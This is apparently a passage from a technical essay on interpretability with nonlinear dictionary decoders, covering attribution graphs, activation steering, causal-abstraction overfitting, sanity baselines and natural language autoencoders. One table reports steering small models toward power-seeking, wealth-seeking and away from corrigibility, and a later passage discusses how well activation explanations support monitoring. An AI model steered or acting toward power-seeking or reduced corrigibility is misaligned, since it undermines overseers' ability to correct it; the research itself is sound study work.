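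Attribution graphs extend exact attribution beyond a single direct path. Because transcoders replace the MLPs, each nonlinear step becomes a latent's threshold, and a long-range effect becomes a chain of exact linear steps from one latent to the next. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each latent in turn and measured the effect on later latents. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence predicted by the graph, which is good for a prediction that needs no interventions. A nonlinear decoder would add an interaction among latents at every link of the chain.

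However, the steps are exact only in the replacement model. One layer after a perturbation, the changes in the replacement model and those in the real model had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the discrepancy grew over later layers. Freezing attention can also remove the most important part of the computation. For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the original graph showed that the answer came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word.

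The reply therefore shows that a linear decoder can't make attribution exact for the whole model. The choice of decoder still matters, because a linear decoder adds no interactions between latents. If two latents in a linear dictionary have a joint effect that differs from the sum of their separate effects, the difference must come from the computation after the decoder. With a nonlinear decoder, it could come from the decoder or from that later computation.

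For example, suppose the product decoder feeds a neuron that computes ReLU(x̂₁ + x̂₂ + x̂₃ − 4). With both latents on, the neuron outputs 7, and with either one alone it outputs zero, so the whole 7 is an interaction. If the researcher deletes the product from the decoder and runs the neuron again with both latents on, the output is 1. The neuron's threshold is enough to produce an interaction of 1, and the other 6 require the decoder's product. A polynomial decoder allows this check, but each pair of interest requires another run. A general network usually has no separate term to delete, so the researcher can't easily tell how much of a measured interaction comes from the language model and how much from the dictionary.

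## Steering through a nonlinear decoder

Steering means altering an activation while the model runs, so that the later layers continue from the altered version. With a linear decoder, the usual way to steer along latent i is to replace x with

x′ = x + α·dᵢ,

where α sets the strength. Because dᵢ is fixed, the activation moves by the same vector on every input. Once a researcher has stored dᵢ, steering needs neither the encoder nor the rest of the dictionary.

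A linear decoder makes the change to the activation predictable, but the same change can still have different effects on behaviour because the later layers are nonlinear. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) examines contrastive activation addition, a common method whose vector is the difference between average activations with and without a behaviour. On many inputs, this vector moves the behaviour the wrong way. The paper attributes this to "sharp" directions, along which a tiny change to the vector causes large and erratic swings in behaviour. Steering along sharp directions alone moved the behaviour the wrong way 53 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the condition.

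### Decoding twice and adding the difference

With a nonlinear decoder, steering takes three steps:

1. Encode x to get the code z.
2. Change the code to z′, for instance by raising latent i by α.
3. Decode both codes and add the difference to the activation: x′ = x + g(z′) − g(z).

The result equals g(z′) + ε, where ε = x − g(z) is the reconstruction error. Using g(z′) alone would discard ε and disturb the model even if the code stayed the same. For a linear decoder, the difference g(z′) − g(z) is D(z′ − z) = α·dᵢ, so the procedure reduces to ordinary steering and does not need the encoder.

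A local version replaces the difference with α times the derivative of g with respect to latent i, evaluated at z. Computing the derivative takes about as much compute as running the decoder once or twice, so this saves little for a single strength. It saves more when a researcher tries many strengths, because the same derivative can be reused for all of them.

In the toy decoder x̂ = (z₁, z₂, z₁z₂), raising z₁ by 1 moves the reconstruction by (1, 0, z₂). This step is (1, 0, 0) when z₂ = 0 and (1, 0, 3) when z₂ = 3. The second step is about three times as long as the first and points about 72 degrees away from it. If the score is the dot product of the reconstruction with (1, 1, −1), as in the attribution example, it rises by 1 in the first case and falls by 2 in the second. A researcher who tested latent 1 only on texts where latent 2 was off would expect raising it to increase the score,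 but it lowers the score wherever z₂ is above 1.

The local version is exact here because the decoder is linear in z₁ when z₂ is fixed. It becomes inaccurate when several latents change together or when the curve bends. Raising both latents by 1 from (2, 3) moves the reconstruction by (1, 1, 6), but the derivative gives (1, 1, 5). On a circle with g(z) = (cos z, sin z), a quarter-turn from (1, 0) ends at (0, 1). Following the tangent instead gives (1, 1.57), which is almost twice the circle's radius from the centre.

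### What the step depends on

With a general nonlinear decoder, a researcher can't compute a steering vector once and reuse it. Averaging over inputs doesn't solve this. If latent 2 is off on 90 per cent of inputs and equals 3 on the rest, the average step for latent 1 is (1, 0, 0.3), which is wrong for both groups.

Some designs limit the problem. With an additive decoder, the step gᵢ(zᵢ + α) − gᵢ(zᵢ) depends only on the latent's own value, so a researcher can tabulate it in advance. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) steers text-to-image models with a formula of this kind. It learns a curve for each concept and an encoder that locates an activation on that curve, then adds the difference between two points on the curve. If the curve is straight, the formula reduces to adding a fixed vector. In PolySAE, the step depends on the other latents, but only through the few weighted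 sums that the decoder squares and cubes. If latent i has weight u in a sum with value p, raising the latent by α changes the square by 2αup + α²u².

Steering also becomes sensitive to the encoder's mistakes. Suppose the activation is (2, 3, 6), but the encoder outputs (2, 1) instead of (2, 3). The reconstruction is (2, 1, 2), and the error, which is added back after steering, is (0, 2, 4). Raising latent 1 by 1 now moves the activation by (1, 0, 1) instead of (1, 0, 3), a direction 27 degrees off. Setting latent 1 to zero gives (0, 3, 4) instead of (0, 3, 0), so 4 of the original product of 6 remains. With a linear decoder, a mistake in latent 2 would affect neither intervention, though setting latent 1 to zero would still depend on latent 1's own value.

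The third difficulty is that steering often produces codes that did not occur in the decoder's training. Steering usually turns a latent on where it would normally be off, which creates unusual combinations. A linear decoder adds dᵢ whatever other latents are active. A joint network or a polynomial decoder also adds whatever interactions it learned for those latents, and training constrains these least when the latents rarely occur together. High steering strengths make this worse, since tripling a latent in PolySAE multiplies its own cubic term by 27. New combinations are not a problem for an additive decoder, but its curves are still unreliable beyond the values they were trained on.

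Linear steering can also push an activation into regions the model never reached in training. A nonlinear decoder adds a second source of failure because it may extrapolate badly, and a bad output alone isn't enough to tell which of the two caused it.

Bilinear autoencoders need a different procedure, because their output is a matrix, which a researcher can't add to an activation. For a latent (w·x)², the researcher can rescale w·x and keep its original sign. For a latent such as (w₁·x)² + (w₂·x)², raising the value to 9 only restricts (w₁·x, w₂·x) to a circle of radius 3, so the researcher has to choose a point on it, for example by keeping the original angle.

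### When a straight step leaves the curve

Fixed vectors have their own problem when a model represents a feature along a curve, because a straight step leaves the curve. On the unit circle, a straight step from (1, 0) to (0, 1) passes through (0.5, 0.5), which is 0.71 from the centre. A step to the opposite point passes through the centre, where no value of the feature is present. If the days of the week were evenly spaced on the circle, the midpoint of a straight step from Monday to Thursday would be 0.22 from the centre.

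The midpoint of the quarter-turn at least points towards the correct intermediate value, but the midpoint of a straight step between points on the six-dimensional curve from the section on curved features may not. Halfway from θ = 0 to θ = 90 degrees, the activation is orthogonal to the curve's point at 45 degrees, while its dot product with each endpoint is 1/3. A later layer that compares the activation with points on the curve would therefore match it more closely to either endpoint than to the point at 45 degrees.

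Restoring the activation's length is not enough to correct this. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) compares ordinary mean-difference steering, which follows the same direction everywhere, with methods that steer on a sphere and then restore the original length. Restoring the length would put the midpoint back on the circle only if the circle were the whole activation. If the activation also contains other features with a combined length of 10, at right angles to the circle, the straight step shortens the whole vector by only 0.25 per cent, and restoring its length leaves the circular part at 0.71.

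A researcher can follow the curve with a linear dictionary by changing several latents together. With four latents along the axes, moving from 0 to 45 degrees means lowering the first from 1 to 0.71 and raising the second from 0 to 0.71. The decoder directions stay fixed, and only the size of each change depends on the starting point. Raising the second latent alone by 1 would give (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Bhalla and colleagues suggest this is why steering with single SAE latents is often weak or brittle. If each latent covers a small patch of a curve, changing only one pushes the activation off it. A nonlinear decoder produces the right combination automatically, but with a linear decoder the researcher first has to find which latents belong together.

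### Experiments with curved steering

Several experiments from 2026 compare curved and straight steering in language models. The three below don't use sparse dictionaries, but they test whether following a curve helps, which is necessary for a nonlinear decoder to be useful for steering.

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's next-number predictions closely matched the distribution. When the researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the activations traced a curve. They then tried to move the model's predicted mean from 300 to 500. Adding half the difference between the average activations for 700 and 300 spread the predictions much too widely by the time their mean reached 500. Moving along a smooth curve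 fitted to the averages kept the spread close to 100.

Here the target lies partway along the path, so the shape of the path matters. But the model also makes wide predictions without steering. When the numbers in the prompt switched abruptly from a mean of 300 to 700, its predictions widened and took about 300 more numbers to settle. The straight step may therefore produce something like the model's ordinary uncertainty, although that still isn't what the researchers wanted. Sarfati and colleagues also found that adding the curve for the mean to the curve for the standard deviation doesn't reproduce the surface on which both vary, so an additive decoder would have to handle the two quantities in one shared group.

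Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested more familiar concepts on Llama 3.1 8B, with questions such as what day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the layer 28 activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They moved the activation from one answer's average to another's in 50 steps, either in a straight line or along the curve. Along the curve, probability shifted from each answer to the next in order. On the straight path, it often jumped between answers that were not neighbours, and unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any of the answers.

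To measure this, they fitted a second curve to the model's normal output probabilities and summed the distance from it along each path. On weekdays, the total was 0.93 for straight paths and 0.34 for curved ones. On ages, it was 13.49 for straight paths and 5.21 for curved ones. Across the four tasks (weekdays, ages, months and letters), curved steering reduced the total by a factor of 2.8 on average.

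This result is partly built into the design. The fitted curve runs through or near the average activation for every intermediate answer, so the model would be expected to give those answers along the way. The researchers' reverse test is better evidence. They searched for activations that would make the outputs follow the normal output curve, then compared the resulting paths with the activation curve. For weekdays, the paths matched it with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for straight lines. For ages, the figures were only 0.47 and 0.24. The search covered only 32 of the 64 dimensions in which they had fitted the curve, so it could not have found a completely different route.

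Straight and curved paths end at the same activation, so curved steering has no advantage when the goal is only to turn Tuesday into Friday. It helps with intermediate values, but short straight steps between the average activations of neighbouring values may be enough for those, since Bhalla and colleagues got smooth changes in output that way. Wurgaft and colleagues knew the order of the values in advance, and their tasks asked the model to name the concept directly. They leave open whether the method extends to traits such as sycophancy, where neither condition holds.

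Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, came closest to the three-step procedure above. Their encoder uses kernel principal component analysis to compute a short code from polynomials of degree 2 or 3 in the activation's entries. They shifted the code along the difference between the average codes for two classes of text, decoded it approximately, and added back the reconstruction error. They compared this with adding a fixed mean-difference vector in two small models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct. The first four rows of the table give the increase, in percentage points, in the probability of choosing the answer that shows the behaviour. The last four rows give the increase in another model's rating, out of 100, of free text. "Corrigible" answers are those that accept human correction.

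| | Llama: curved / straight | Phi: curved / straight |
|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 / 16 | 14.9 / 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 / 15 | 6.7 / 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 / 14 | 25.4 / 0.6 |
| Corrigible | 17 / 21 | 93.4 / 2.1 |
| Excitement | 37.9 / 41.4 | 90 / 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 / 54.9 | 75 / 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 / 85.7 | 100 / 61 |
| Sadness | 19.5 / 15.4 | 100 / 85 |

Curved steering did better than the fixed vector in seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons, but in only three of the eight free-text comparisons. On Llama, it raised free-text ratings by 28 points on average, compared with 49 for the fixed vector. These results don't support the paper's claim that curved steering consistently does better. The large gains on Phi depend on a weak baseline, because the fixed vectors barely affected its multiple-choice answers, even though they raised its free-text ratings by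 61 to 90 points. Steering strengths are also hard to compare between the methods, because a shift of a given size in the code can produce a large or small change in the activation.

The experiment confirms that the best step varies with context in real activations. When Raval and colleagues made the same small shift in the code at many different activations, the resulting directions fell into separate clusters. On artificial data, curved steering's advantage grew with curvature, and the two methods performed similarly when the data were nearly flat. The drawback is that the encoder and the approximate decoder have to run for every generated token.

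The method in *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) instead learns its path in training, moving the activation in several steps. The paths start in a direction shared by many concepts and then bend towards a region specific to each one. The paper concludes that effective steering requires curved, multi-step interventions that vary by token. But the later layers receive only the final activation, so a single straight step to the same point would have exactly the same effect. The curve matters because the required vector changes direction with the steering strength and the starting point, while a fixed vector always points the same way. One method learning curved paths also doesn't show that every effective method needs them.

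### PolySAE's steering experiment

The main steering test of a sparse dictionary with a nonlinear decoder comes from *PolySAE*, and it used fixed vectors. The researchers chose 27 concepts that combine two latents, such as "Keystone", the name of an oil pipeline, from a latent for Canada and one for oil. For each concept, they added the two decoder directions and injected

α(dᵢ + dⱼ)

into the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, at every token position, while the model generated 50 tokens. They wrote 12 neutral prompts per concept, giving 324 pairs of prompt and concept, and recorded the rank of the target word among the model's predictions for the next token. They compared PolySAE's directions with those of an ordinary SAE and with no steering.

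PolySAE's directions improved the target's rank over no steering in 230 of the 324 pairs (71 per cent) and worsened it in 3. When the results were averaged by concept, they did better than no steering on all 27 concepts and better than the ordinary SAE on 21. The mean advantage over the ordinary SAE was 41.5 places. That figure is hard to interpret without the starting ranks, because GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, and a rise from 45th to 3rd matters far more than one from 5,045th to 5,003rd.

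If the two dictionaries were equally good, the chance of 21 or more wins out of 27 would be about 0.3 per cent. But the researchers took the concepts from their own examples of PolySAE's interactions, which may favour PolySAE. The scoring also accepts only one target per concept. For the prompt "The controversial cross-border pipeline project is called the", PolySAE's directions led to Keystone XL and the ordinary SAE's led to the Trans Mountain pipeline, which also carries Canadian oil.

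A second measurement suggests why PolySAE's directions worked better. For each concept, the researchers took the difference between average activations on 20 sentences with the concept and 20 without, and compared it with dᵢ + dⱼ from each SAE. The mean cosine similarity was 0.37 for PolySAE and 0.31 for the ordinary SAE. PolySAE was closer on 11 concepts, farther on 2, and tied on 14.

Both results concern the linear part of the decoder. The injected vector contains no interaction term and is the same in every context, so this is ordinary linear steering with directions from a different training run. The equivalent in the toy decoder would be to add (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which leaves the third entry unchanged because only the product can change it. The experiment is evidence that training with interactions improved the linear directions, although the factored form of PolySAE's linear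 part may also have contributed. It doesn't support the paper's statement that "the learned interaction directions causally steer model outputs".

To test that statement, the researchers could keep the same PolySAE and prompts, and compare the full step g(z′) − g(z) with its linear part, scaled to the same length. If the full step moved "Keystone" further up the ranking, the interaction terms would be contributing something that the model uses. A third condition could replace the interaction vector with a random one of equal length, to check whether the improvement depends on the interaction vector's direction.

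## Does a nonlinear dictionary explain the model or add a second one?

PolySAE's untested interaction terms are one case of a general problem. A dictionary is meant to explain a model by finding parts that the model itself uses. A low reconstruction error shows only that the code z contains enough information for the decoder to compute x. A matrix decoder can only add up fixed directions, so a low error means that the activation is close to a sparse sum of those directions. If the decoder is a network, some of the structure in its output may come from its own calculations. A nonlinear encoder raises the same doubt, because a latent may result from a calculation that the model never performs. The researcher would then have a second network that reproduces the first one's activations and also needs to be explained.

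Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, distinguish identifying an activation from describing what it does. A code can pick out the right activation even if its parts correspond to nothing in the model. They make this point about autoencoders whose code is English text, but it applies to any dictionary.

### An intervention that supports the wrong algorithm

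The usual remedy is to intervene on a latent and check whether the model responds as we would expect from the latent's label. With a nonlinear dictionary, this test can be misleading even when the model responds exactly as expected.

Suppose a network stores two bits as x = (a, b), and its later layers output 1 if the second entry is above ½ and 0 otherwise. The output is always b, and a has no effect on it. A nonlinear dictionary could describe these activations with the latents a and c, where c is 1 if the two bits differ. An encoder with two hidden units can compute c = |a − b|, and the decoder

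g(a, c) = (a, a + c − 2ac)

reconstructs every activation exactly. The label "the two bits differ" predicts perfectly when c is active, but the network never compares the bits. A linear decoder couldn't use this code. If the four inputs are equally common, b is uncorrelated with both a and c, so no weighted sum of them explains any of its variance.

Suppose a researcher believes that the network first computes c and then outputs 1 if exactly one of a and c is 1. To test this, the researcher runs the network on (1, 0), where c = 1, and replaces c with its value on (0, 0), which is 0. The hypothesis predicts an output of 1. The decoder turns the new code into (1, 1), and the network outputs 1. All 16 pairs of inputs give the predicted result, even though the network only copies b and only the encoder and decoder compare the bits.

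If the researcher instead swaps the activation's component along a fixed unit vector w, the same test fails. The second entry goes from 0 to −w₁w₂, which is never above ½.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. In the framework they study, causal abstraction, a network implements an algorithm if interventions on the two have matching effects. An invertible function φ, called an alignment map, turns an activation into new coordinates and assigns some of them to each variable in the algorithm. The researcher runs the network on one input, swaps in a variable's coordinates from another input, applies φ⁻¹ and lets the network continue. Interchange intervention accuracy is how often the network's output then matches the algorithm's.

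If φ can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task matches the network perfectly under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs give different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

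The second assumption lets φ recover the input from the activation, and the third ensures that φ⁻¹ can always find an activation that produces the required output. Sutter and colleagues call the result a form of extreme overfitting. They show that, ignoring rounding, the second assumption almost certainly holds for transformers with random weights, but acknowledge that the third can fail in theory.

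The theorem doesn't show that anyone could learn such a map from data, so they also trained some, using networks that are invertible by design. In their first task, a small network received two pairs of vectors and had to output true if the vectors were equal within both pairs or within neither. With linear maps, the variables for the two equalities were much harder to find in the third layer than in earlier ones. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the choice of map. On untrained networks with random weights, the most complex maps still reached over 80 per cent accuracy.

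The second task used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The prompts mention two people, one of whom gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The algorithm has a single internal variable, the order in which the names appear. Nonlinear maps matched randomly initialised models of every size to this algorithm with 100 per cent accuracy. In the largest model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps.

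The theorem doesn't cover the results on random models, because those models don't solve the task. These results are more worrying in one respect, since the maps must have supplied a solution that the models lacked. However, accuracy was low when the test prompts contained names absent from the maps' training data, showing that the maps had learned something about particular names.

### What carries over to a dictionary

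Sutter and colleagues trained each map to make one chosen algorithm match the model. A dictionary is trained only to reconstruct activations from a sparse code, with no algorithm or model output as a target. So the theorem doesn't imply that a nonlinear dictionary will support whatever its user believes.

But good reconstruction doesn't prevent the problem. Every alignment map φ in these experiments is invertible, so φ⁻¹(φ(x)) = x, and the map and its inverse form a perfect autoencoder. The maps for random language models thus had zero reconstruction error and perfect intervention accuracy for a variable that those models had not learned to use. Sparsity adds a restriction, but a weak one if the decoder is flexible enough to assign an unrelated vector to each pair of latents. Searching tens of thousands of latents for one that fits a hypothesis also restores some of the freedom that training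 without a target removed.

Linear maps reduce the risk but don't remove it. *Parasite Features* (2026) studies cases where a linear alignment map links causally unrelated features so that together they imitate a variable in the researcher's hypothesis. In one task, the paper found that a more expressive map could make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. Even when a match is genuine, exact agreement under interventions doesn't establish where the network represents each variable, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out.

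### Control tasks for probes

Researchers had a similar debate about probes. A probe with hidden layers may compute a property itself instead of reading it from the activations, or it may memorise the answers. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed detecting memorisation with control tasks, which keep the same words but give each distinct word a random label. If a probe does much better on the real property than on the random labels, memorisation is less likely to explain its success. Others measured the trade-off between a probe's accuracy and its complexity. According to Sutter and colleagues, the debate was never resolved.

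In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) steered six language models on 12 tasks by adding fixed vectors to their activations. In 10 of the 72 task-model combinations, steering worked even though the model's own output matrix could hardly ever recover the right answer from any layer of the unsteered model. A two-layer probe recovered the answer in five of these cases, which suggests that the model stored it nonlinearly, and failed in the other five. A control task led Nadaf to reject six further probe successes, all on naming the colours of objects. Those probes had the right colour among their top ten guesses more than 82 per cent of the time, but only because some colours were much more common than others.

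A similar control for a nonlinear decoder would pair each code with the activation from a different input and train the decoder on these false pairs. Any improvement over predicting the average activation would be memorisation. This control wouldn't detect the problem in the two-bit example, because that decoder uses a short formula that holds for every input. It would fail to fit the false pairs and so pass the control. Control tasks can show that a decoder hasn't memorised its data, but not that the model performs the same calculation as the decoder.

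### What the model's own linear maps imply

The main argument for a linear decoder is that transformers read their own activations through linear maps. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) states this as a theorem. If a weighted sum w·x recovers a feature, only the component of x along w affects that reading, and w is the same in every context. The paper applies the theorem to the output matrix and to the matrices that determine what an attention head copies between positions.

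They also looked for such directions in Llama 3 8B. For example, they compared the activation for the name "France" with activations for indirect descriptions of France and of other countries. Across four kinds of concept, activations for names were more similar to those for descriptions of the same thing than to those for descriptions of others in 86 to 98 per cent of attention heads. This is good evidence that many categories have a consistent direction, but it doesn't rule out curved features.

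The theorem covers only features that a weighted sum can recover, so it assumes most of its conclusion. Saurez and colleagues' own experiment shows that an MLP can recover information that a weighted sum can't. They trained a small transformer on division in modular arithmetic and replaced its linear output layer with an MLP. The MLP was about 95 per cent accurate, while a linear probe on the same activations was only about 20 per cent accurate. In some training runs the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe then succeeded too.

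Most MLP blocks inside a language model are more like that MLP than like the output matrix. In GPT-2 Small, each block computes 3,072 weighted sums of a 768-entry activation and applies a nonlinear function to each. A 3,072-by-768 matrix normally loses no information, so the linear first step doesn't prevent the block from using a curve or a product of features. Lee and colleagues note that the theoretical results most often cited for linear features apply only to the last layer, where only the output matrix remains. The argument from architecture is therefore strong at the end of the model, but in earlier layers only experiments can show which kinds of structure the next block uses.

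Successful linear probes don't settle the question either. Kutluozen and colleagues' random networks also passed a linear probe. They then trained networks with 1,024 hidden units to output two known quantities. A linear probe recovered both quantities perfectly with or without a penalty on large weights, but the quantities explained 99 per cent of the variance in the activations with the penalty and only 78 per cent without it. Networks with the same probe score can therefore have quite different geometry. In six pretrained vision models, they found more linear structure than random features would produce, but far less than a fully linear representation would have.

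### Baselines with less to find

If a dictionary explains what a model has learned, it should do worse when the model has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this for linear SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They then ran an automated interpretability test on 100 latents from each SAE.

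The descriptions of latents from random models often scored about as well as those from trained models, particularly for the larger models, and reconstruction measures were also similar. The clearest difference was in how many different tokens activated a latent. In trained models this number grew in later layers, whereas in random models the latents mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. A random transformer still passes on information about its input, so those simple latents may describe it correctly. A high interpretability score therefore isn't evidence that the dictionary has found something the model learned.

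Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised parts of the dictionary instead. One version fixed the encoder at random values and another fixed the decoder. In a third, each decoder direction could move during training, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point had to stay at or above 0.8. On Gemma 2 2B, these baselines came close to fully trained SAEs:

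| | Baseline | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These figures seem to come mainly from the third version, which is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 to almost any feature, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The baseline therefore allows a lot of learning, but the near-equal scores show that these tests don't distinguish a well-aligned dictionary from a poorly aligned one.

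Their experiment on synthetic data had N = 3,200 known features in M = 100 dimensions, with K = 20 active on average and some much more common than others. Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features while explaining about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent. The test is severe, because the activations have barely enough dimensions for so many features under the compressed-sensing condition K log(N/K) ≤ M, but it supports the same conclusion, that a linear dictionary can also reconstruct activations from the wrong components.

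Nobody seems to have published baselines like these for a nonlinear dictionary. The most useful one would compare trained and random models on the nonlinear decoder's advantage over a linear decoder with the same L0 and number of weights. If the advantage were just as large on the random model, it would not reflect anything the trained model had learned. It would also help to fit a nonlinear decoder to Korznikov and colleagues' fixed random encoder. The encoder's latents have no learned meaning, so the error would show how well a flexible decoder can reconstruct from an arbitrary code.

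Another baseline is Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. It contains no curves or clusters, but a flexible decoder can still reconstruct it better than a linear one. For example, a nonlinear decoder can approximate points in a round two-dimensional Gaussian cloud using a single latent that represents position along a tight spiral, even though the data contain no spiral. If neighbouring turns are a quarter of a standard deviation apart, the error is about 0.3 per cent of the variance, compared with about 0.6 per cent for a linear dictionary with 24 directions and one active latent. A nonlinear decoder's gain on real activations is therefore evidence of nonlinear structure only if it exceeds the gain on matched noise. Shuffling each principal component separately across inputs gives a similar baseline that also preserves each component's distribution.

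### Agreement between training runs

If the data determine the latents, dictionaries trained from different random starting points should agree on them. General nonlinear decoders have no columns to compare, so researchers would have to match latents across two dictionaries by when they activate on the same text, then check that changing matched latents has the same effect on the reconstruction.

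Linear SAEs don't pass this test easily. Korznikov and colleagues cite several studies in which the result depended heavily on the starting point. They also noticed that decoder directions tend to stay close to their starting values, so two runs that share those values could agree for reasons unrelated to the model. Among nonlinear designs, the best evidence comes from bilinear autoencoders, whose latents agreed much better across runs as a group than individually.

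Disagreement between runs would show that at least some latents are arbitrary, but runs could also agree on latents that the model doesn't use. Suppose the bits a and b in the earlier example are equally often 0 and 1, and match on 90 per cent of inputs. A code with latents for a and b has one active latent on average. A code with latents for a and c has only 0.6, because c is active on just 10 per cent of inputs. Training for sparsity could therefore lead every run to c, which the network never computes. In a linear dictionary, it similarly favours giving the common combination (1, 1) its own direction.

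### Interventions on a latent

Interventions are still the most direct evidence that a model uses a latent. Šekrst and Geld use as their standard an experiment where Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A latent for Texas became active before the answer, and when the researchers replaced it with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The original model produced this answer, even though the latents came from a transcoder. A transcoder that misrepresented the model's calculation would tend to predict effects that didn't occur.

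The decoder in that experiment was linear. A nonlinear decoder has more ways to produce the predicted effect because its step can vary with the input, so it is important to test on inputs unlike the dictionary's training data, as Sutter and colleagues did with new names. Researchers should also state in advance which outputs they expect to change and which to stay the same. Comparing the full decoded step with its linear part, as suggested for PolySAE, would then show whether the nonlinear terms improve the prediction.

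None of this would reveal a problem with the two-bit dictionary, because its decoder is correct on every input. The hypothesis that the network compares the bits leads to no false predictions, and its only fault is that it is more complicated than necessary.

### The length of the decoder's description

A possible way to measure this complexity is to count how many bits it takes to describe the activations using the dictionary:

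total length = L(g) + Σ [L(z) + L(x − g(z))],

where L is a length in bits and the sum is over all activations. A more complicated decoder increases the first term and is worthwhile only if it shortens the codes or the errors by more. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed a test of this kind for probes in 2020.

For dictionaries, this measure would penalise large decoders very little. With 24,576 latents, Abraham's decoder with one hidden layer has about 20 million more weights than a linear one. At 16 bits per weight, that adds about 320 million bits, or less than one bit per activation if there are 400 million activations. When 128 latents are active, recording one more takes over 7 bits to identify it, plus the bits for its value. A decoder that needed one fewer active latent per input would therefore save far more bits than its extra weights add, even if nobody could understand it.

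Interpretation depends on how much of the decoder a person has to examine to predict the effect of one latent. For a linear decoder on GPT-2 Small, they have to examine 768 numbers, which are the same for every input. For Abraham's decoder, they need the latent's 1,536 weights into the hidden layer, another 1.2 million weights from there to the output, and the values of the other active latents. For an additive decoder, they need only the latent's own small network. These counts are rough because many weights may be unimportant, and no one seems to have published measurements of how far a nonlinear decoder's description can be shortened.

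The closest evidence comes from the alignment maps, where the complexity of the map could distinguish the trained language model from the random one, but accuracy alone couldn't. Eight-layer maps fitted the largest Pythia model at every stage of training, whereas maps with one or two layers became perfect only later, and linear maps came close only once the model was fully trained. Researchers could make the same comparison with dictionaries by finding the simplest decoder that reaches a given error on a trained model and on a random one.

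Sutter and colleagues say that this pattern inclines them to favour linear representations, but that they can't justify the intuition formally. Linear maps also sometimes achieved higher accuracy than the model itself had on the task, so the maps may have learned part of the solution too.

### When the decoder is a language model

In the most extreme nonlinear design, the code is English text, and the encoder and decoder are both language models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) adapts one copy of a model to turn an activation into a short text, and another to turn the text back into an activation. Both copies first learn from summaries written by Claude, then train together to reduce the reconstruction error. Training on the summaries alone gave an explained variance of about 0.3 to 0.4,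 and joint training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The researchers point out that nothing in this objective requires the text to be related in meaning to the activation.

A forum post, *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, tested how much this matters on Qwen2.5-7B. It trained two autoencoders, one starting from ordinary summaries and the other from deliberately false ones. After joint training, they explained 70 and 68 per cent of the variance. A language model checked their claims against the original text and rated only 7.6 per cent of the first autoencoder's claims as plausible, down from 21 per cent before joint training, and 0.7 per cent of the second's.

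Part of the explanation may be that even the false texts usually quoted the last token correctly. An autoencoder trained only on the paragraph about that token explained 67 per cent of the variance. The experiment used one fairly small model and little data. Of the autoencoders compared, Anthropic's version for Claude Opus 4.6 gave by far the most plausible descriptions, with 64 per cent of its claims about themes and 24 per cent of its claims about details rated plausible, but it explained the least variance, at 61 per cent.

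*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measures the gap between identifying an activation and describing it more directly, by using a separate model to score candidate descriptions. The true description scored higher than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It scored higher than fluent versions of itself containing one, two or four false claims only 56 to 64 per cent of the time, where chance is 50 per cent.

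In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that joint training made the texts more useful for predicting the model's behaviour but also added more unsupported details. These details increased more slowly when they trained the decoder to predict the whole range of activations compatible with a text instead of a single one.

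Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the texts by intervention. Before Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the second line of a rhyme, the text for its activation mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, decoded both versions into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The model changed its rhyme to match about half the time. This shows that the decoded difference affects the output. But the decoder is a language model that can itself convert "mouse" into a suitable activation, so the intervention might succeed even if the original text was wrong about the model's plan.

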